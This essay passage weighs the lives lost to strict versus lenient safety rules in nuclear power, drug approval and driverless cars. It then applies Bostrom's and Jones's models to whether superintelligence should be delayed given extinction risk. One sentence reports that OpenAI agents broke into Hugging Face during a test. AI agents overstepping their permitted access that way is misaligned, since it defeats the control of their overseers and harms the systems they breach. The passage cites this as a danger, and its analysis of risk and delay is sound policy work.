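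In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said he couldn't find any case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too numerous to count. But the victims of delay are sometimes visible. In 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They already had the disease, or had friends who did, so they knew who might die because of a delay.

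### Nuclear power

Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (2023) uses nuclear power as a warning against certainty. The activists of the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Aaronson argues that they tied reactors up in bureaucracy and kept raising the cost, on the principle that a competitive reactor "ipso facto hasn't been made safe enough". As a result, he argues, the world burned more fossil fuel and the activists helped cause the climate crisis.

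Aaronson then doubted his own moral. He wrote that global warming might turn out to be the only thing holding off another ice age, in which case the activists will have saved civilization after all. He concluded that people should distrust any detailed scenario for the coming decades, whether utopian or apocalyptic. One of his readers defended the activists, arguing that they must have thought oil was about to run out and so couldn't have foreseen that they were prolonging the use of fossil fuels.

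Deaths from air pollution are easier to estimate than deaths from climate change. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that mostly coal plants would otherwise have generated the reactors' electricity, and multiplied the amount of electricity by published death rates. Coal causes about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), nearly all through air pollution, and gas causes about three. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power itself had caused about 4,900 deaths.

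That last figure may be too low. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, but the radiation also causes cancers that appear decades later. In 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Doctors can't tell a cancer caused by Chernobyl from any other, so these victims are as anonymous as those of coal. Even so, 1.84 million is 48 times the top of that range.

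The comparison with coal matters more, because nuclear power would have prevented fewer than 200,000 deaths if the alternative to reactors had been gas plants. Kharecha and Hansen also compared a world with reactors to one without them, which doesn't show how many more reactors people would have built under looser rules.

Closures are a clearer test because the reactors already existed and researchers can see what replaced them. Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power plants to train a statistical model that predicted how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and his co-authors estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost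 at $12 billion a year. In the published 2022 version, they lowered the cost to between three and eight billion euros, still mostly from deaths. If 1,100 deaths a year is roughly right, the closures would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Chernobyl about once every fifteen years to save lives overall.

Reactors stopped across Japan, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less electricity and that more people died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If people in the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

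Lenient regulation also did harm in Japan. In 2008 the company that ran the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach it, but the company did not build defences against one, and no regulator made it do so. The authorities have attributed one death to radiation from the accident and more than 2,000 others in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. Many of those 2,000 were old and sick people whom officials evacuated in a hurry. Some of them might have lived if the evacuation had been smaller or slower, so caution may also have caused some of the deaths.

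These studies support Aaronson's claim that replacing nuclear power with coal kills people. His claim that activists and regulators made reactors too expensive is harder to test. In 2017 Peter Lang calculated that if reactors had kept getting cheaper as they did until the late 1960s, nuclear power would have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent 9.5 million deaths, on his most favourable assumptions. This is the largest estimate of the harm from strict standards and also the least reliable, because it extends a short early trend over nearly half a century.

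American utilities had other reasons to stop building. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and the utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed over half of the increase in the cost of American reactors between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. A critic of regulation can answer that the rules also raise soft costs, since workers and supervisors are paid while they wait for an inspector. But South Korea has regulators too, and its reactors became cheaper as it built more of them to similar designs. Safety rules probably caused some of the increase in American costs, but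 nobody has shown convincingly how much.

### Medicine

Thalidomide is the standard example of the harm a lenient rule can allow. A West German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative safe enough to buy without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. By late 1961, doctors had traced a wave of birth defects to the drug, and the company withdrew it. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Many had severely shortened arms or legs, and about 40 percent died around the time of birth.

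The United States largely avoided thalidomide injuries, although at least 17 American children had them, several because the manufacturer had given doctors free samples to try on patients. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, thought the manufacturer's evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She became more suspicious when British doctors reported that the drug damaged nerves. Kelsey had no evidence that it caused birth defects, but she could block it because the company had to show that it was safe. This burden of proof protected people from a harm that nobody had identified.

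Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended the automatic approval of drugs that the FDA didn't object to in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had already blocked thalidomide under the old law, so the episode is a weak argument for requiring proof of effectiveness.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the new law had reduced the number of new drugs. Companies had introduced about 40 a year before 1962 but only about 16 a year afterwards. To separate the law's effect from other causes, Peltzman used data from before 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the market. That relationship implied that without the law companies would have continued to introduce about as many as before, so he attributed nearly all of the decline to the law.

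Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law had kept out mostly good drugs rather than useless ones, and that it hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines. He reasoned that doctors who had tried a useless drug would stop prescribing it. If many new drugs before 1962 had been useless, their sales should have faded as doctors learned, and sales of drugs approved under the new law should have held up better. He found little sign of either pattern.

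Later evidence weakens both steps. The number of new drugs peaked in 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the American law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline.

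Peltzman's trust in doctors looks even less justified. The FDA had to review whether the drugs it approved between 1938 and 1962 worked, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked. Peltzman could have replied that his method gave more weight to drugs that sold well, and that many of the ineffective ones may have sold little.

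Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) later estimated the harm from both errors in years of life. A 1992 law had let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They attributed a loss of at most 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and that companies later withdrew as unsafe. They didn't count harm from drugs that stayed on the market. The law also didn't change the standard of evidence, so their result concerns the speed of review rather than its strictness. A regulator may be able to reduce the harm from delay considerably just by hiring more reviewers.

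### Driving

The estimates for nuclear power and medicine were made after the fact. For driverless cars, RAND, a research organisation, considered the effects of a strict standard in advance. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a demand for perfection might be impossible to meet and so end the industry, which is premise 3 again. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, tried to estimate the harm a strict standard would do. It compared letting people buy driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

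Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast autonomous cars would improve, how quickly people would buy them and how much they would drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two. In the first, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they account for 80 percent of miles after 30 years. But they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

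Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in nearly all of them over the first 15 years as well. This result is almost inevitable given the assumptions that the early cars are already safer than human drivers and only get better, so each year of waiting loses lives. How many lives are lost depends on how long developers need to make the cars nearly perfect without selling them. Kalra and Groves expected this to be slow, because the cars learn from the miles they drive and test fleets are small.

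Kalra didn't recommend the most lenient rule. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the report suggested that a "middle ground" might save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that makes driverless vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

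Something like this backlash has happened twice. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while the employee meant to be supervising it was looking at her phone. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. Leniency therefore led to a death and a serious injury, and may also have delayed some of the benefits it was supposed to bring forward.

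Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded it city by city. Nobody sold the public a car that was 10 percent safer than a human driver that year. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 expected with average drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 percent less common.

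Waymo's researchers took the human rates from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They counted every crash in which another vehicle or person hit a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. People fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

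A company has an interest in such results, but researchers without that interest have reached similar ones. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22 percent of the remaining 736 cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares types of crashes and needs no mileage data, says its results point the same way.

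The result depends a good deal on which human drivers researchers choose for comparison. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers in the whole urban area, including Oakland, but Waymo mostly drives in the dense city itself. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, report that after the company's commercial launch in San Francisco, its cars drove in places where people crash over 30 percent more often than in the county as a whole.

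The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk. For example, a fleet might save many passengers but kill more pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such transfer so far, since its cars injured pedestrians in 93 percent fewer crashes than human drivers would have.

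Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a useful comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would have produced only about three deaths over the same distance. The record also covers only Waymo. No other operator publishes enough mileage for anyone to calculate its crash rate, and a lenient rule would let all of them onto the road.

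Optimists can reasonably argue that this record justifies letting Waymo's cars onto the road before anyone could prove them flawless. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths caused by human drivers. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads.

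But Waymo's record also suggests that RAND overestimated the harm a strict rule would do. Waymo's cars have already passed the 90 percent mark for serious injuries, 14 years before the date in RAND's strict scenario. Even over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, they had about 80 percent fewer injury crashes. A regulator who insisted on 75 percent from the start might therefore have kept out weaker competitors while delaying Waymo very little, although insisting on perfection would have kept out Waymo too.

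### When people can't learn from the first failure

A pessimist can accept all these numbers and still deny that they are much evidence about superintelligence. In each case the harm was limited to some people, and others could see it and respond. Doctors noticed the deformed babies and got thalidomide off the market. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the Chernobyl type. Cruise took its cars off the road within weeks. Leniency had good results on average because these failures were survivable, so the average is a poor guide to a failure that isn't survivable.

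By a rough calculation, even a small risk of extinction outweighs such gains. In RAND's scenario, releasing driverless cars early saves 520,000 more lives than waiting. If an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a chance of about one in 15,000 is enough to cancel that gain, even without counting future generations. Many optimists would put the risk from superintelligence higher than that, though they would also expect superintelligence to save far more lives than driverless cars.

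In the same 2023 post, Aaronson suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until language models had done at least 0.001 percent of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Counting only American road deaths, that is about 0.4 deaths a year. This threshold would be very strict for a harm that grows gradually, but it gives no warning of one that arrives all at once. Aaronson knew this, and wrote that for anyone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "nothing else is relevant". He guessed that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. One reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance below 30 percent, in which case Aaronson should have opposed going ahead by his own standard.

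The choice of nuclear power, medicine and driving as cases also favors the optimists' argument. Manufacturers put asbestos into buildings for most of the twentieth century, and because the cancers it causes take decades to appear, it still kills more than 200,000 people a year. A list that began with asbestos and leaded petrol would make lenient standards look much worse, even though neither substance threatened to kill everyone.

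Nuclear power, however, weakens the pessimists' reply, because a cautious rule doesn't always lead to mistakes that people can correct. The harm from a reactor accident is mostly regional, while the carbon dioxide from a coal plant spreads around the world and much of it stays in the air for centuries. To the extent that strict rules led people to use coal instead of reactors, the rules replaced a regional danger with a global one that is much harder to reverse.

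Strict standards always cause some loss, even when they are clearly right. The FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006, with strict precautions against its use in pregnancy. A permanent ban would have denied those patients a useful drug. Researchers can estimate such losses, though often only to within a factor of several, and a pessimist who wants to hold back superintelligence should give people an estimate of what they would lose in the meantime.

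## What would be lost by delaying superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and the effects of ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure these diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, some of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived for centuries. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest estimate of these lost benefits. The paper shocked some of his admirers because his earlier work had done much to convince people that AI might cause human extinction.

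Roman Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that people who give up superintelligence will still die, whereas a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has only a small chance of dying on any given day but will probably die within months. Surgery might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains years of better health. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

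Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. But Yudkowsky and Soares are warning of human extinction, whereas without superintelligence people would die one at a time and their children would carry on. Bostrom sets this difference aside by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

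### Forty years or 1,400

Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

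Let x be the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This is the break-even probability for a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 left, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

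The 97 percent limit therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he chose that number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He also denied that the calculation shows a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that people would live longer on average, and it leaves out who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first.

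One reader questioned Bostrom's assumption that everyone would receive the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the limit would fall to 25 percent. The other 99 would run that risk with no benefit. Another reader objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst possible outcome. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the limit would be just under 49 percent.

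A third reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the formula also implies that it would be better to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores inequality, and that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing a technology to develop. Those are good reasons, but neither is part of the formula. The example also shows how little the formula has to do with extinction, because the surviving 3 percent could rebuild, which would be impossible if everyone died.

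### What a year's delay has to achieve

People can also wait and launch later, when researchers have made the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The chance of catastrophe is p₀ today and shrinks at a rate r. If the launch comes after t years, a person alive today can expect to live another

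E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years.

Suppose the risk today is 20 percent. Launching at once gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. If everyone waits a year, the average person lives 0.99 years in the meantime and has a 97.5 percent chance of reaching the launch. To match 1,120 years, the launch must then succeed with probability (1,120 − 0.99)/(0.975 × 1,400), or about 82 percent, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to below about 18 percent. The required reduction is roughly the 2.5 percent of people who would die before the launch multiplied by the 80 percent chance of a very long life they would lose, or two percentage points.

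But Bostrom's death rate is too high for such a short delay. With eight billion people, a rate of 1/40 means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. He spreads each person's risk evenly over their remaining life, whereas most people face little risk now and much more in old age. With the real number of deaths, a fall of a little over half a percentage point would justify a one-year delay. The same simplification understates the deaths during very long delays, since it implies that 8 percent of the people alive today would still be alive in a century.

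The required fall in risk also depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, a fall of about a third of a percentage point would be enough, even with Bostrom's death rate. People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether another year of research would reduce the risk by that much.

### How the best launch date moves

In the timing model, waiting raises life expectancy as long as the risk is above

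(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If researchers reduce the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch superintelligence once the risk falls to about 19 percent. If they halve it every year, the threshold is about 3 percent. If they reduce it by only a hundredth each year, the threshold is 69 percent, because many people would die during a longer wait and the risk would hardly fall. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold but not the threshold itself.

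Bostrom then added three refinements. First he discounted the value of future years by 3 percent a year. Then he assumed that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally he gave extra years diminishing returns, using a curve from health economics. The best delays under these assumptions are as follows.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, cut by 10% a year | 50% risk, cut by 10% a year | 50% risk, cut by 1% a year | 80% risk, cut by 1% a year |
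|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| With discounting and life twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay | 27.1 years |
| With all three refinements | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the benefit lies far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. It rises to 72 percent if life after launch is twice as good.

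Even the best launch dates in this table can carry a high risk. With all three refinements, people who started at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone and cut it by a tenth each year would launch when the risk was still 21 percent. Those who started at 80 percent and cut it by a hundredth each year would launch at 58 percent. Someone who puts today's risk at 1 percent should launch immediately unless safety research is extraordinarily fast.

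Bostrom thinks safety research will advance fastest just after developers have finished a system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from having such a system. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three and a half months afterwards, and by 25 percent over the following year. The risk nearly halves over those last two periods. If developers start at a risk of 20 or 50 percent and can choose their speed, they do best to follow what Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", finishing the system at once and then pausing for about 16 months.

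Bostrom assumed this burst of progress and did not measure it. In most versions of the model, he also assumed that a finished system is harmless until launch, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. He tried a version in which the death rate doubles while people wait with a finished system, and found that the best pause often became shorter. A shorter pause makes sense if more advanced AI would remove the new dangers, but those dangers are also a reason not to rush to finish the system.

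Bostrom warned that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence will be launched, and an attempt to delay it could drive research underground or become a permanent ban. His calculations are therefore more useful for estimating what would be lost in an ideal delay than for deciding whether governments should try to impose one.

### Wealth and extra years of life

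In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones began with income instead of lifespan. In the version that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, AI makes the economy grow very fast but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. Jones asked how long people should use such an AI before switching it off.

Jones values a year of life today at about six times a person's annual consumption. If another year of AI carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, that risk is as bad as a 6 percent cut in consumption, so it is worth taking to become 10 percent richer. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the risk then offsets the whole gain from growth.

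When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c years of consumption. That value reaches ten when people are e⁴, or about 55, times as rich as today, which takes 40 years. By then the total chance of extinction is about one in three, the level of risk that Jones says logarithmic utility can justify.

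The answer changes sharply with stronger diminishing returns. If risk aversion is 2, the value Weitzman used in his climate example, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. People should stop when they are only 57 percent richer, after four and a half years and a total risk of about 4 percent. If risk aversion is 3, they should stop at a total risk of about 2.4 percent, close to the 2 percent that Aaronson guessed he would accept. Even in the logarithmic case, a yearly risk of 2 percent instead of 1 would outweigh the growth from the start, and people should never switch the AI on.

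When risk aversion is 2, money can also improve a year of life only up to a limit. On Jones's scale, a year at today's income is worth 6 and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7. Ignoring the growth people would have had anyway, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of no more than one in seven.

Extra years of life don't have this limit, because someone who lives 80 more years instead of 40 at today's income gets twice as many good years. Without discounting, that gain would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones likewise found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. This explains much of the gap between his cautious results and Bostrom's. A person who expects superintelligence mainly to make people richer should accept only a small risk, while one who expects it to end ageing may accept a large one.

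In a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones asked what people should pay to make AI safer. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. How much to spend on AI safety also depends on how far the money would reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

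If the money did speed up safety research, it would also reduce the need for delay. In Bostrom's basic model, people who start with a 50 percent risk and cut it by a tenth each year should wait 9.4 years and launch when it is about 19 percent. If they could halve the risk every year, they should wait 3.9 years and launch when it is about 3 percent. Optimists and pessimists should both want this earlier and safer launch.

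### Counting people who don't exist yet

In 2003 Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* began with an argument for speed: the energy of the stars could support an enormous number of people, so each year that humanity delays spreading through space means a vast number of possible lives are never lived. But if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose only about a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, which is 1 percent of a billion.

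On those assumptions, a year's delay at a 20 percent risk is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk by less than a billionth. For people alive today, Bostrom's 2026 model requires a reduction of about two percentage points to justify the same delay, more than 20 million times as much. The two results are compatible because they cover different people.

Someone can also take a position between the two. A modest concern for future generations makes a short delay much easier to justify. Suppose you value humanity's future after the present generation as much as all the extra years that people alive today would gain. Only the present generation would lose anything significant from a short delay, so the fall in risk needed to justify it halves, to about one percentage point. If you value the later future nine times as much as those extra years, a fall of about a fifth of a point is enough.

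A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the person-affecting view was a terrible guide for society and that choosing it settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, since governments spend much less on distant dangers than on services for today's voters. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. The critic seems right, and the intermediate cases show how much the difference matters.

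But counting future people doesn't always favour a long delay. If superintelligence would end other dangers that carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and the AI risk is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the AI risk by at least about 0.08 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which he found worrying.

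In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress in general can make an eventual catastrophe less likely, because humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. They make an exception for cases where the acceleration itself adds to the danger. Pessimists think a race to superintelligence is such a case, so they can accept the general argument and still want to slow AI down.

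### Who would take the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people want the trade-off in Bostrom's calculation. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects most to find the question absurd rather than give an answer such as 95, 20 or even 1 percent.

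This is a plausible guess rather than a survey result. On Bostrom's assumptions, such a refusal would be strange. By the same arithmetic, someone with 40 years left who refused a 1 percent risk would be valuing 1,360 extra years at less than five months of their present life. They might refuse because they don't believe the offer, because they care more about their children and humanity than about their own lifespan, or because they think a life of normal length is enough.

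Bostrom considers the idea that a life is full at about 70, and agrees that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because old age now brings illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which superintelligence might remove. As evidence that old people value more time, he cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study does show that they wanted to live, but it also shows how reluctant they were to give up time they already had for something better, as people would have to do in Bostrom's gamble.

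He concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The diminishing returns in his model can explain that refusal, but they are too mild to change the main result much. Without discounting, they lower the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent.

Häggström's more basic objection is that nobody has asked people for their consent. A heart patient agrees to surgery, and nobody else dies if it fails. Launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including children and people who had refused. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

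Consent matters even more because people's interests differ. Suppose again that the risk is 20 percent. By Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should agree to wait a year only if the risk would fall below about 12 percent. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in the coming year is about one in 1,400, should prefer to wait even if the risk wouldn't fall at all. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the best launch date forward. He adds that old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, but he expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

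An optimist can reply that nobody asks dying patients whether they consent to a delay. A worldwide vote would include them, though many would die before the result took effect. People generally need permission to expose strangers to a deadly risk but not to refrain from building a machine, which supports Häggström's position. This argument is weaker when a government forbids others to build the machine, because the government is then preventing a possible rescue and owes the patients some justification.

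### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's figures also depend on how long people would live without superintelligence. With an average of 40 years of life remaining and a 20 percent risk, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. If ordinary medicine raised the average to 100 years, the delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.7 points, because people would be much more likely to still be alive when safer AI arrived.

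Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. About as many people would then die during the wait as would die in less than ten years at present death rates. He also calculated the best pause if the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as developers had a system ready. In one scenario with a 50 percent risk at that point, the best pause rose from 1.3 years to 6.3 with 3 percent discounting, and to about 15 years with 1.5 percent.

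He thinks a rapid improvement is unlikely, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Trials would also slow treatments designed by a superintelligence, unless it made trials unnecessary. Yet his basic model gives people the full benefit at launch. One reader complained that he hadn't estimated how likely medical progress without superintelligence was, although he worked through many rates of progress in AI safety. Another pointed out that less general AI could also bring large medical benefits.

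The losses from delay depend on which AI systems are delayed. A ban that stopped only superintelligence would leave researchers free to use narrower systems against cancer and ageing. The losses would be greater under MIRI's proposed limit on training runs, because it would also rule out large new models that might have helped those researchers.
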